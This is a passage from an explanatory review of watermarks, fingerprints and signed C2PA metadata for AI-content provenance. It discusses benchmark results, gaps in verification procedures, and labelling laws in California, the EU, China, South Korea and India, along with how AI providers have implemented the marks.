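The study does not measure how often a watermark or fingerprint leads back to the right manifest. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) reports a large test of this. All three authors work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but did not make any of the methods they tested.

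In 2024, NIST found that the C2PA specification did not yet name any soft bindings. By September 2026, the C2PA's list had 53 entries, made up of 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available methods, including 12 watermarking methods in various configurations and 35 fingerprinting methods. For images, they used a registry of 98,985 product photographs.

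To compare watermarking and fingerprinting directly, the researchers watermarked registered files, altered the marked copies in many ways, and tried to recognise each copy by both methods. The image changes included compression, cropping, rotation, added text and simulated re-photographing. The table shows one pairing for each medium.

| Medium | Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark succeeds | Fingerprint succeeds | At least one succeeds |
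|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | TrustMark-Q and DINOv2-S | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | Video Seal and ISCC Video-Code | 92% | 62% | 92% |

Combining the methods helps less than one might expect. If the image watermark and fingerprint failed independently, at least one would succeed for about 85% of copies:

1 − (1 − 0.62)(1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.85

The actual combined figure was 69%, because the same changes often defeat both the watermark and the fingerprint. Neither worked on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, or pictures pasted onto another photograph or into an image of a screen. A screenshot cropped to the picture alone is much easier to handle. The watermark did better with added noise and text, and the fingerprint did better with extra borders and slight rotation. A stronger fingerprint raised the combined figure to 78%, but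 its training data is licensed only for non-commercial research.

The video result is less impressive than it looks because Kazempourradi and colleagues counted a success if the watermark was close enough to the one they expected, which is easier than identifying an unknown clip among many. The audio watermark holds only 16 bits, enough for 65,536 identifiers, so a registry with more recordings than that would have to give some of them the same identifier.

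These figures also show how strict Young and colleagues' standard is. The edits change the file's bytes, so the hash will not match even when the watermark or fingerprint finds the right manifest. None of those edited copies would reach high confidence under the Microsoft scheme, so the public would learn nothing about them from it, even though soft bindings are good at finding the records of altered copies.

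### Finding the wrong manifest

A false match attaches someone else's history to a picture. Given four versions of each unmarked image, TrustMark's decoder reported a valid watermark in at least one version for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant. The decoder corrects errors so readily that it sometimes turns random bits into a valid code.

A checker can avoid this if it knows which watermark to expect. If an unmarked picture produces random bits, the probability that at least *k* of *n* bits match the expected ones is

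*P* = 2⁻ⁿ Σ C(*n*, *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits from *n*. For TrustMark's 100 bits, requiring 74 matches brings the probability below one in a million. With this rule, none of the 85 unmarked test images produced a false match. For a 16-bit watermark, even a perfect match has a probability of about 1.5 in 100,000, so no threshold can reach one in a million.

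The risk of a false fingerprint match grows with the size of the registry. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match and the registry holds *N* files, a search for an unregistered picture produces *Np* false matches on average. If *p* is one in ten million, the benchmark's registry would produce about one false match per 100 searches, and a registry of ten million files would produce about one per search.

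Near-copies cause many of these errors. For example, the product photographs included the same artwork on different phone cases. When Kazempourradi and colleagues treated such variants as separate items, they had to set the threshold so high that every fingerprint method they compared recognised fewer than a quarter of the altered images.

Collomosse and Parsons found that a second check on each candidate match was essential for excluding errors. Adobe has not released the network it uses for this check, so Kazempourradi and colleagues tried another method, which looks for the same small details in corresponding positions. It did not help at a comparable rate of false matches, because the near-copies share those details.

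The benchmark also revealed two practical problems with the three-pillar design. First, adding a watermark can change an image's fingerprint. For 62% of images, the fingerprint computed with ISCC, an open international standard, no longer matched that of the unmarked original, so a company should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. Second, publishing fingerprints in manifests can leak information about the image. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a neural network that could reconstruct recognisable thumbnails from several kinds of fingerprint. They recommend keeping raw fingerprints on the company's server, which would require a change to Collomosse and Parsons's browser check.

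Neither method is secure against a determined attacker. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 87% of unrelated test images match a chosen target under one of the best fingerprints by changing colours by at most four steps on the 256-step scale. They conclude that a soft-binding match should only suggest a candidate manifest. Young and colleagues similarly insist on a hash.

### When the manifest and watermark disagree

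A hash match does not help when the manifest is misleading. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studies AI images that have both an AI watermark and a valid manifest describing only human editing. The C2PA specification allows this because it does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image.

The researchers, from Case Western Reserve University and the University of California, Los Angeles, generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL. They prepared four versions of each:

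- no watermark and no manifest
- a watermark only
- a watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI
- a watermark and a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor

They also compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of each watermarked image before signing it with the misleading manifest. This added 1,500 images, for a total of 3,500.

The researchers submitted an example with the misleading manifest to the public Content Credentials Verify site, which described the image as edited and did not mention AI. The site's only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves. A certificate from a trusted authority would have removed that warning.

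Nemecek and colleagues propose a simple check in which software reads both the manifest and the watermark. It reports a contradiction if a valid manifest does not disclose AI but the image has an AI watermark. It counts the watermark as present if more than 75% of its 256 bits are correct. The check classified all 3,500 images correctly. Unmarked images averaged 50.2% correct bits, about what chance would produce, and no watermarked image fell below 90%.

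The perfect score depended heavily on the test conditions. Nemecek and colleagues used one robust watermark, Pixel Seal, and fairly mild edits, such as a 10% crop. In the soft-binding benchmark, cropping pictures to 70% of their width and height reduced TrustMark's correct bits to about 60%. After that much damage, the joint check would miss the watermark and accept the misleading manifest. The test also included no signed photographs of real scenes, so it does not show how the check handles them. If someone forged an AI watermark on a real photograph, the check would report a contradiction, and an attacker could use that result as a reversal attack.

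Even so, the study exposes a gap in Microsoft's procedure. Young and colleagues' checker stops when it finds a valid manifest with a matching hash, so it would never read the contradictory watermark. If the signer were on the trusted list, the checker would give the misleading file high confidence. In five of the 15 combinations missing from the appendix, a file's manifest matches but its watermark leads to a different record, which is one way such a contradiction could appear.

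Young and colleagues could fairly reply that high confidence means only that the signer made the assertions. In one passage, they also compare the manifest's hash with a copy on the company's server, which might reveal a replacement manifest. Their appendix and their definition of validation omit this step. Reading the watermark even when the manifest is valid would be safer, but it would require an extra check on every file and a new kind of result to explain to the public.

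### What should the public see?

Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results and giving weaker evidence to forensic investigators. They fear that people would trust a watermark or fingerprint match too much. Research cited by NIST supports this caution, since labels about incomplete provenance reduced trust in honest content.

The advice carries a risk for genuine footage. Suppose an eyewitness films a police shooting on a phone that does not sign videos. A checker that shows only high-confidence results would show nothing for that video or for an unmarked fake of the same event. As signing becomes more common, people could doubt the eyewitness's video because it has no result.

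Young and colleagues recognise this danger and cite recordings of human rights abuses as an example. They suggest that checkers might eventually display a message that they cannot establish a file's provenance. There seems little reason to wait, since a checker could already explain that most real recordings have no credentials.

A checker that followed the advice would also withhold useful evidence about synthetic pictures. It would not mention the watermark in the screenshot of the flooded street, even though the watermark is a good sign that AI was involved. OpenAI's public tool reports a watermark even when there is no matching manifest. This is more helpful to someone who wants to know whether the flood happened, but the same kind of report could discredit a real photograph after a trivial AI edit.

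Young and colleagues accept weaker results if the display clearly separates them from stronger ones, so a compromise is possible. A checker could report a watermark when enough bits match that chance is an unlikely explanation. It could also report that the file has changed since signing and show the stored thumbnail for comparison. Fingerprint matches, and results from decoders that falsely detect a watermark in several percent of unmarked pictures, would still be for specialists only. Whether ordinary users would understand the difference is untested.

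### Questions for further research

Young and colleagues leave most questions about users to later work. These include how people react to a mixture of files with and without credentials, how to describe a video that combines real and synthetic scenes, and how a social network could show provenance in the feed so that people don't have to visit a separate site.

Another question is who should keep the stored manifests. In 2024, Collomosse and Parsons proposed separate repositories linked by a shared ledger. In 2026, Young and colleagues still treated the choice between a central collection and a decentralised system as open. A shared system could help with reversal attacks. If a photographer registered a picture on the day it was taken, a checker could find that earlier record even after someone else signed a copy as synthetic.

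Nobody has tested the complete sequence of manifest, watermark, fingerprint and hash on files that have circulated online. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how many copies each method could recognise, not how often a working service would return the right answer. Nemecek and colleagues want to extend their joint check to audio and video and to find a clear way to tell users about contradictions. They also suggest that the C2PA could require software to check files for an existing watermark before signing them, which would catch some misleading manifests before publication.

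## A review of what bills and laws say about watermarking

The law partly determines whether AI companies, platforms and camera makers adopt these methods. *AI Watermarking*, by Fábrega and colleagues, compares how US and EU lawmakers describe the methods with what the methods can do. All four authors work at US universities, and two of them, Andrés Fábrega and Miranda Christ, also worked on Zhao and colleagues' formal survey.

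### How they chose and read the documents

The team searched legislative trackers and government websites for terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes". The search covered 1 January 2022 to 3 January 2025, when a session of the US Congress ended. The team found 50 documents and dropped one as irrelevant. Of the remaining 49 documents, 43 are legislative: 32 from 18 US states, ten from Congress, and the EU's AI Act. The other six are guidance, briefings and similar documents from US agencies, the White House and the European Parliament.

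Two researchers coded the documents, which means that they tagged passages by theme. They worked through 31 documents in six rounds, discussing disagreements as they went, and settled on 56 codes in 13 categories. Then they coded the rest independently. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, a measure of how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.86 means the coders agreed on 93% of decisions. This high agreement shows only that the coders applied the codes consistently. They also don't say whether they calculated kappa before or after discussing their disagreements.

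The totals reflect what legislators proposed more than what the law requires, because only seven of the 43 documents became law. The paper calls the other 36 "rejected", but most expired when a legislative session ended. New York's seven bills count as much in the totals as the seven enacted laws combined. The collection also ends before the main marking duties in California and the EU took effect, and the team left out China and South Korea to keep the work manageable.

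### Six questions to ask about a bill

Fábrega and colleagues break each bill down into six parameters: the content it covers, the uses it covers, who must do what, which mechanisms it accepts, what those mechanisms must achieve, and the penalties. They apply these to the *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024). SB 1000 rewrote much of the Act on 30 September 2026. The table compares the original Act with the enacted text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026).

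| Parameter | Act as passed in 2024 | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, audio and video that the provider's AI system created (for some duties, also altered) | Images, audio and video that it created or altered, except by minor modifications such as cropping |
| Uses | All, except games, television, films and "interactive experiences" not made by users | All, except games not made by users and, until 2029, assistive technology |
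| Who must do what | Providers with over 1 million monthly users must add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible label and supply a free detection tool | All providers of publicly accessible systems must add a hidden disclosure and supply a free checking tool, which can be a third party's |
| Mechanisms | Any, if consistent with industry standards | Any, if compliant or interoperable with industry standards |
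| Requirements | Provider, system version, time and identifier; hard to remove | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content; hard to remove or tamper with |
| Penalties | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | The same, plus $50,000 for falsely claiming to be assistive technology |

The hidden disclosure could be a watermark, metadata or both. The law calls it "latent", as opposed to a "manifest" disclosure that people can see or hear.

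### What the bills ask for

The first two of the ten trends identified in the study concern what counts as AI-generated. Seventeen bills cover content made with any use of AI, in phrases such as "generated in whole or in part with the use of artificial intelligence". Read literally, that includes an email with corrected spelling and almost any photograph from a modern phone. Another eight cover only "substantial" use of AI, a term they do not always define. Five cover changes that alter what a reasonable person would take the content to mean, and ten cover fake content that appears real. The last approach leaves out obviously fake sexual images of real people, which can still do serious harm.

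Bills also differ on who must disclose the use of AI. Twenty-six put the duty on people who use AI tools, but only for particular purposes, most often political advertising. This gives regulators far more people to supervise and raises problems of anonymity and free expression. A Colorado law requires users to record the name of the tool and the time of creation in the file's metadata, which few would know how to do.

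Fourteen bills require AI providers to watermark every output, but researchers define a watermark as a property of a model, which marks its output only under certain conditions. For example, a chatbot asked for a single vowel has only five possible answers, which is too few to encode a hidden date and time, so a provider could not comply with a literal reading of such a bill.

Seven bills would ban the removal of disclosures. Compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can remove some watermarks, so people could violate these bans without knowing it. Researchers also have to remove watermarks to find out how robust they are. Only Ohio's bill limits its ban to people who intend to conceal that AI made the content.

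The next two trends concern the form and content of the disclosure. Five bills require a "watermark" without defining the word. A Pennsylvania bill defines it as a mark placed on an AI-generated image or video and requires it to cover 30% of the content with at least 50% opacity, which suggests a visible label. A federal bill specifies the exact wording of a disclaimer but not where it must appear.

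Twenty-nine bills specify what the disclosure must contain. Eight require details of the AI tool, and four require details of the content's creation, such as its date or author. Fábrega and colleagues object that these details may invade privacy and may not fit in a watermark. They use California's Act as an example of the second problem, because text watermarks can usually carry only a few bits. The Act is a poor example because it does not require anyone to mark text, and it lets providers give the details through a link to a permanent web page. With such a link, an image watermark would need to carry only an identifier, and TrustMark has 72 bits for one.

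The last three trends are about checking and enforcement. Of 14 bills that require a hidden disclosure, only two, both Californian, mention how anyone would detect it. A watermark that nobody could detect would satisfy the literal wording of the other 12. Ten of the bills address robustness, in general terms, and none addresses any other technical property. None sets a limit on false positives or requires protection against forgery.

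Six of those ten measures call for disclosures as robust as is "technically feasible". That standard changes as research advances, and it can only be applied if watermarks can be ranked by robustness. Ranking them is difficult because one image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another may do the opposite. Greater robustness also reduces quality. For example, a visible mark is most robust when it covers the whole picture.

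Finally, the bills do not explain how an authority would prove a violation. No method can reliably identify AI content that carries no mark, so it is hard to show that a political campaign left one out. Violations are easier to prove when the duty to mark content falls on providers, because an official can generate pictures with the provider's tool and check them for the mark.

Four of the six other policy documents (NIST's overview, the White House executive order and the two European Parliament briefings) discuss the methods and their technical limits in far more depth than the bills do. Legislators could therefore have found much of this information while drafting.

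### Open questions and recommendations

The study raises ten open questions, with these reasons:

1. **What should count as AI-generated, and should this depend on the context?** AI is now built into many ordinary tools.
2. **Who should be responsible for disclosure?** An app may run on another company's model, so more than one firm could be the "provider".
3. **Who should design and run the systems?** None of the 49 documents discusses this.
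4. **Can a ban on removing disclosures spare ordinary activities and research?** Accidental and deliberate removal can look alike.
5. **Which methods suit which purposes?** A law that names a particular technology may soon be out of date, but a vague one leaves providers guessing.
6. **Which technical requirements belong in a law?** Legislators could name the important properties and leave the details to standards bodies.
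7. **How can anyone prove a violation?** Detection and labelling both make mistakes.
8. **How should the rules apply to open models?** People can modify them, and some were public before any law existed.
9. **How can disclosures be made easy to understand?** One European Parliament briefing observes that users largely ignore ordinary notices. It suggests that AI could write in a style that people recognise as artificial.
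10. **How can the rules respect free speech and the press?** Louisiana's governor vetoed a bill partly over the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US.

The paper says it makes five recommendations but lists six. It first advises lawmakers to tailor requirements to the context, because blanket rules are more likely to restrict speech or criminalise ordinary behaviour. It also recommends more study of privacy, since disclosures could let others track what people create and might conflict with data protection law.

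Fábrega and colleagues want policymakers to help choose which technical properties watermarks should have, instead of leaving the choice to engineers. For instance, someone might cite a watermark as proof that a company's model made an offensive image, but most watermarks can be forged. A law meant to support such accusations has to require unforgeable watermarks. Policymakers should also decide whom to trust with the detection service, because its operator could give false answers.

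The fifth recommendation is to take great care before criminalising removal, because broad computer crime laws have already discouraged useful security research. The sixth is to explain how disclosure would reduce a particular harm. People committed fraud, plagiarised and spread disinformation long before generative AI, and a label saying that AI made something would not have stopped them. This recommendation is probably the most important of the six, because the explanation determines which method, if any, a law should require.

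### California's rules in late 2026

California has since answered some of these questions for images, audio and video. Legislators delayed the Act's start date from January to 2 August 2026. *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that month that compliance was incomplete. SB 1000 revised the Act eight weeks after the start date and took effect immediately. It ends any pending lawsuit over conduct that the revised Act allows.

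The revision drops the duty to offer users a visible label. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, feared that visible labels would make people assume unlabelled content was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both points are reasonable. Without the visible label, people would depend on platforms to read the hidden disclosure for them.

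SB 1000 also covers companies that license a model and then change it. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosure, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Once notified, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If it does neither, the provider must report the failure to the state's attorney general. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

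A 2025 amendment, AB 853, adds duties for social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must look for provenance data in standard formats, tell users when that data reliably indicates that content came from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly strip the data or its digital signature where keeping them is technically feasible.

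This could change the results of tests like The Washington Post's, in which all eight platforms removed a video's credentials. But the amendment doesn't prohibit platforms from recompressing a picture, so a manifest could survive and still fail validation.

From January 2027, websites that host downloadable models also must not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required disclosures. This rule addresses open models legally but does not solve the technical problem, because users can disable most watermarks after downloading a model, and fine-tuning can erase those built into the weights.

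Cameras and phones first produced for sale after 1 January 2028 must, by default, record the manufacturer, the model and the time in a hidden disclosure, and must let users choose whether to include it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* lists the Consumer Technology Association among the amendment's opponents. The law does not require a camera's disclosure to be hard to remove, so it requires more durable marks on AI images than on real photographs.

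### "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove"

The 2024 Act required the hidden disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Fábrega and colleagues quote this as an example of a flexible requirement. It also shows how legal wording and technical capability can differ.

Signed metadata alone cannot meet the standard, because the Act requires the record to stay with the content and a screenshot does not preserve it. TechInformed notes that C2PA makes provenance information tamper-evident but does not make the embedded metadata impossible to remove. A tamper-evident record reveals changes only while it is still attached. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker Announces California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Takes Effect* blurs this distinction by describing the required information as "tamper-evident".

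A provider could add a watermark that links to a stored manifest. Whether that makes the disclosure "extraordinarily difficult to remove" depends on which alterations count. TrustMark, for example, survives added text better than a 15-degree rotation, which anyone can do on a phone. The Act doesn't specify which edits the disclosure must survive, a minimum detection rate, a type of attacker, or how much image quality a provider must sacrifice for a stronger mark.

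There is still a good case for a demanding standard. Without one, a company could comply by adding plain metadata that disappears the first time someone uploads the picture. Fábrega and colleagues themselves argue that companies have little commercial reason to mark their output, citing a survey in which 30% of users said watermarks would put them off using ChatGPT. A standard tied to what is feasible also gets stricter as methods improve, so legislators don't have to name a product that may soon be obsolete. And a watermark that some experts can remove can still be useful, since most people who share a picture don't try to remove it.

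Young and colleagues prefer to raise legal expectations gradually, as methods become ready for use at scale. They note, for example, that robust watermarks for purely black-and-white images are still lacking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called watermarking as a whole "in its infancy" and said that common screenshot tools can strip watermarks relatively easily. This is truer of metadata than of current image watermarks, many of which survive a plain screenshot.

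SB 1000 kept the demanding phrase and extended it to "remove or tamper with". It also moved the words about technical feasibility to the start of the section, so they now limit the whole duty to add a hidden disclosure. This helps with content that no current method can mark well, but it may also let a provider that adds no disclosure argue that none was feasible. On the other hand, the 2024 Act required the listed details only where this was feasible "and reasonable". SB 1000 dropped the second condition, which could make it harder for providers to object to the cost.

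The committee also warned about reversal attacks that use an AI tool to mark a real photograph, and the revision does more to address these. Under SB 1000, a system that only crops, resizes or recolours a photograph no longer has to mark it. A system that makes a trivial AI edit outside this list, such as adding a cloud, would still have to mark the photograph.

The uncertainty matters most to small developers, which SB 1000 brought under the Act. If courts count violations only by the day, a year of non-compliance would cost $1.8 million, which is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. The phrase works as a goal, but providers can't test their products against it. Regulators or a standards body could fix this by listing common edits, such as compression, cropping and screenshots, and setting a minimum detection rate after each and a maximum false positive rate. They could then raise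 the detection rates over time, which would keep the standard demanding and address Young and colleagues' concern.

### China, South Korea and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must add to the file's metadata a hidden label containing the provider's name or code and a content number. Content that could mislead the public also needs a label that people can see or hear. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

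Chinese platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If it is missing, they rely on the user's declaration or other signs of AI, and describe the content as possibly or suspectedly AI-generated. The public therefore sees degrees of certainty instead of a yes or no, though the weaker labels depend on users' honesty and fallible detectors. The measures also ban malicious removal, alteration or forgery of labels. The word "malicious" should protect someone who only compresses a picture, much as the intent requirement in Ohio's bill would.

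South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires AI businesses to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and to label its output. Realistic deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise, although artistic works can carry the label in a way that does not spoil them. For other output, a machine-readable mark is enough if the business also informs the user. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

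India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amendments apply to synthetic images, audio and video that look or sound real, and exempt routine editing. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. An earlier draft required visible labels to cover at least 10% of the image, but the government dropped this requirement. The final rules still call for "permanent" metadata, which raises the same difficulty as California's phrase.

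## How the EU's marking rules combine the methods

Unlike California's Act, the EU's AI Act covers text, and its official compliance code calls for combining watermarks with signed metadata. The code is the largest practical trial so far of the combinations that NIST and Young et al. discussed.

### Who must mark what

Article 50 of the Act sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and people who use them. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

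Article 50(4) applies to "deployers", meaning organisations and individuals who use AI for more than private purposes. They must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose when AI wrote or altered a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deployers must still disclose a deepfake that carries a provider's hidden mark, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out.

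Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act days earlier, postponed other parts but kept this date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. However, it gave providers four more months for systems that were on the EU market before 2 August, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

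That grace period ended on 2 December. Providers that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The ban in the title began the same day and covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Two layers, except for plain text

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. About 190 organisations had signed by mid-August, according to Anthropic.

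The Code assumes that no single technique can currently meet all four conditions for most content. Signatories must therefore use two layers, as the table shows. Free-form text, such as a chat reply or the words on a web page, cannot hold metadata.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark | Who can use the watermark detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required | Anyone who may see or hear the content |
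| Text in a structured file | Required | Required | Anyone who may see the content |
| Free-form text of 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required | Possibly only verified experts |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required | Not applicable |

A single layer is also enough for certain physical products that keep their output inside a closed system. Providers may replace the two layers with another method if they can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

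The Code combines metadata with a watermark, as NIST and Young and colleagues would advise. However, it does not require the watermark to contain an identifier that leads back to a stored manifest, which is the link that makes the pair most useful. A provider could comply with a watermark that signals only that AI was involved, and a screenshot would then lose everything else in the record.

An early draft also called for fingerprints or logs where necessary, according to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*. In the final Code, they are optional and not sufficient on their own. That fits Zhao and colleagues' objections to logging, and Young and colleagues' view that fingerprints suit investigators better than the public. Detectors that look for traces of AI in unmarked content are also optional, because the European Commission considers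 them too immature. Their high error rates on unfamiliar generators support that decision.

The Code's treatment of text is harder to reconcile with the surveys. The 200-token threshold, roughly 150 English words, is defensible for unedited text, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected nearly all marked passages of that length. However, the Code also lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes that marks should survive, and rephrasing usually removed the watermark in Milis and colleagues' test.

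### Conditions without pass marks

The Code defines the four conditions in more detail than the Act does. Marks are *effective* if people can find and understand the detection results, which providers assess by studying users. They are *reliable* if detection is accurate on unaltered content of different lengths and kinds. They are *robust* if they withstand deliberate attacks and ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, and printing and scanning. They are *interoperable* if detection works across different companies' systems. A provider's marks have to meet the conditions jointly, so metadata can make up for a weakness in the watermark and vice versa.

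EU signatories have to test whether someone could copy a mark onto other content or alter it to misrepresent where the content came from. This is more specific than anything Fábrega and colleagues found in US bills, none of which required protection against forgery.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Providers test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and the authorities can review the results. Two companies could therefore report good figures that nobody can compare. Zhao and colleagues' limit on false positives is much stricter than a low error rate on a varied sample, because it has to hold for every possible text.

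Another measure helps with reversal attacks on real photographs. An AI tool should keep any recognisable metadata on the files people give it, as far as feasible. A photograph signed by a camera would then keep evidence of its origin. The Code also encourages providers to record any changes the AI made, such as removing an object.

That evidence may not reach readers, because the Code only encourages signatories that run social networks or search engines to preserve metadata. California, by contrast, will bar large platforms from knowingly stripping it.

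### Tools for checking the marks

Every signatory must supply a way to detect each kind of mark it uses, normally free of charge. Providers with fewer than 1 million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. The detection service must delete submitted content immediately after checking it. Users can download a signed copy of the result, which could be useful in a dispute. A company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one recognises older marks.

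For free-form text, providers may restrict detector access to verified experts until better methods arrive. The stated reason is that weak results could mislead the public. This is a better reason than the risk of helping attackers, who can usually remove a text watermark by rephrasing, even without a detector.

The Code requires detection results to state whether they come from metadata, a watermark or something else. Young and colleagues would rather show the public only high-confidence results, which a watermark alone cannot provide. Under the Code, a person who uploads a screenshot of an AI image can at least learn that it contains a watermark.

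The Code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for a first step towards the common standard that Zhao and colleagues wanted. Signatories can build a common interface for querying one another's detectors, or run a shared detector. They can also add a "signpost", a second mark that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector, or find another equally effective solution. With a signpost, people wouldn't need to run every company's detector on every file. Since anyone can read the signpost, someone could probably copy it onto a real photograph, but the detector it identified should then find no watermark.

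### Open-weight models

The duty in Article 50(2) falls on providers of AI *systems*. Developers of models released on their own may choose to sign the Code, which encourages them to build in a watermark that later products can use. Signatories' terms of use must prohibit people from deliberately removing metadata marks. For open-source releases, the documentation need only mention leaving these marks in place as good practice.

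WITNESS (2026) criticised the second draft of the Code for leaving people who spread disinformation with "zero friction". It proposed that developers add marks during training, that people who fine-tune a model preserve them where feasible, and that hosting platforms make sure the models they distribute keep or gain a mark. The final Code does not require any of these measures.

The proposal would make marking harder to avoid, but current methods cannot fully implement it because in-model watermarks do not reliably survive fine-tuning. The duty on hosting platforms looks more achievable, and California is about to impose a version of it.

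### How providers have responded

In September 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon were the only major providers known to put imperceptible watermarks in their output. By August 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the video company Synthesia had committed to the Code, Slashdot reported. The law seems to have been the main cause of this change. Fábrega and colleagues had suggested that adoption might need legal pressure, and Anthropic states that it watermarks text to comply with the AI Act.

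Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The watermark also appears in text customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. By early December, the company had added it to models as old as Claude Opus 3. Anthropic says the watermark may be unreliable for six older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

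Files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images, carry signed C2PA metadata, which anyone can check with a free tool. Anthropic's documents mention no watermark for these images, although the Code requires one. The images therefore appear to have only the metadata, which a screenshot removes.

The French company Mistral released its marking tools on the day the grace period ended. *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes a text watermark combined with C2PA metadata on supported files. Marking is always on in Vibe, the company's assistant, even when it runs other companies' models. It is off by default for developers who build products on Mistral's models, since they may prefer a different marking method. Those developers must ensure that their own systems comply.

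Customers who run Mistral's models on their own machines must create their own watermark secrets, sign files with their own certificates and store the keys. Mistral therefore doesn't hold the secrets, but marks may become undetectable if a customer loses a key.

Mistral offers a public page for checking both kinds of mark, which is more public access than the Code requires for text. Mistral warns that the check can miss marked text and flag unmarked text, and that one AI-written passage may cause it to flag a whole document.

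Microsoft (2026) uses three layers for text in its Office programs:

- Files that its Copilot assistant creates carry C2PA metadata, but this may disappear once people edit the document, because the standard does not yet support shared editing in Office.
- An "Office provenance marker", an identifier stored inside the file, stays there through editing. It shows that someone created or edited the document with an AI-enabled version of Office, and not necessarily that AI wrote any particular part.
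- The underlying model watermarks the text it writes, and users need the model provider's tool to detect this.

The marker is useful because office documents change constantly. But Microsoft describes only the C2PA layer as digitally signed, and Young and colleagues at Microsoft want checkers to ignore unsigned metadata. The marker is also weak evidence of AI authorship because it may be present even when AI wrote nothing.

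OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata and SynthID on images, which matches the Code's two layers. Its watermarking still focused on images and audio in August, two months before it announced an extension to text, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

### Objections to the marks

Anthropic's announcement drew the loudest complaints, even though Google had used a similar text watermark for years. In one complaint about quality, Tsai (2026) asked how software could bias a model's word choices without affecting meaning or readability. Claude's method changes only the source of the randomness in those choices. The Next Web (2026) reports that Google tested the original version of the method on roughly 20 million Gemini responses and found no measurable difference in quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts also rejected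 the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing.

A more serious objection is that the mark does not distinguish trivial from deceptive uses of AI. Masnick argues that a label meaning "some AI was used" treats people writing in a second language or with a disability the same as people who set out to deceive. Some novelists fear that a mark left by light editing could ruin their reputations. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes the transparency but notes that a mark cannot show how much AI shaped the ideas in a text.

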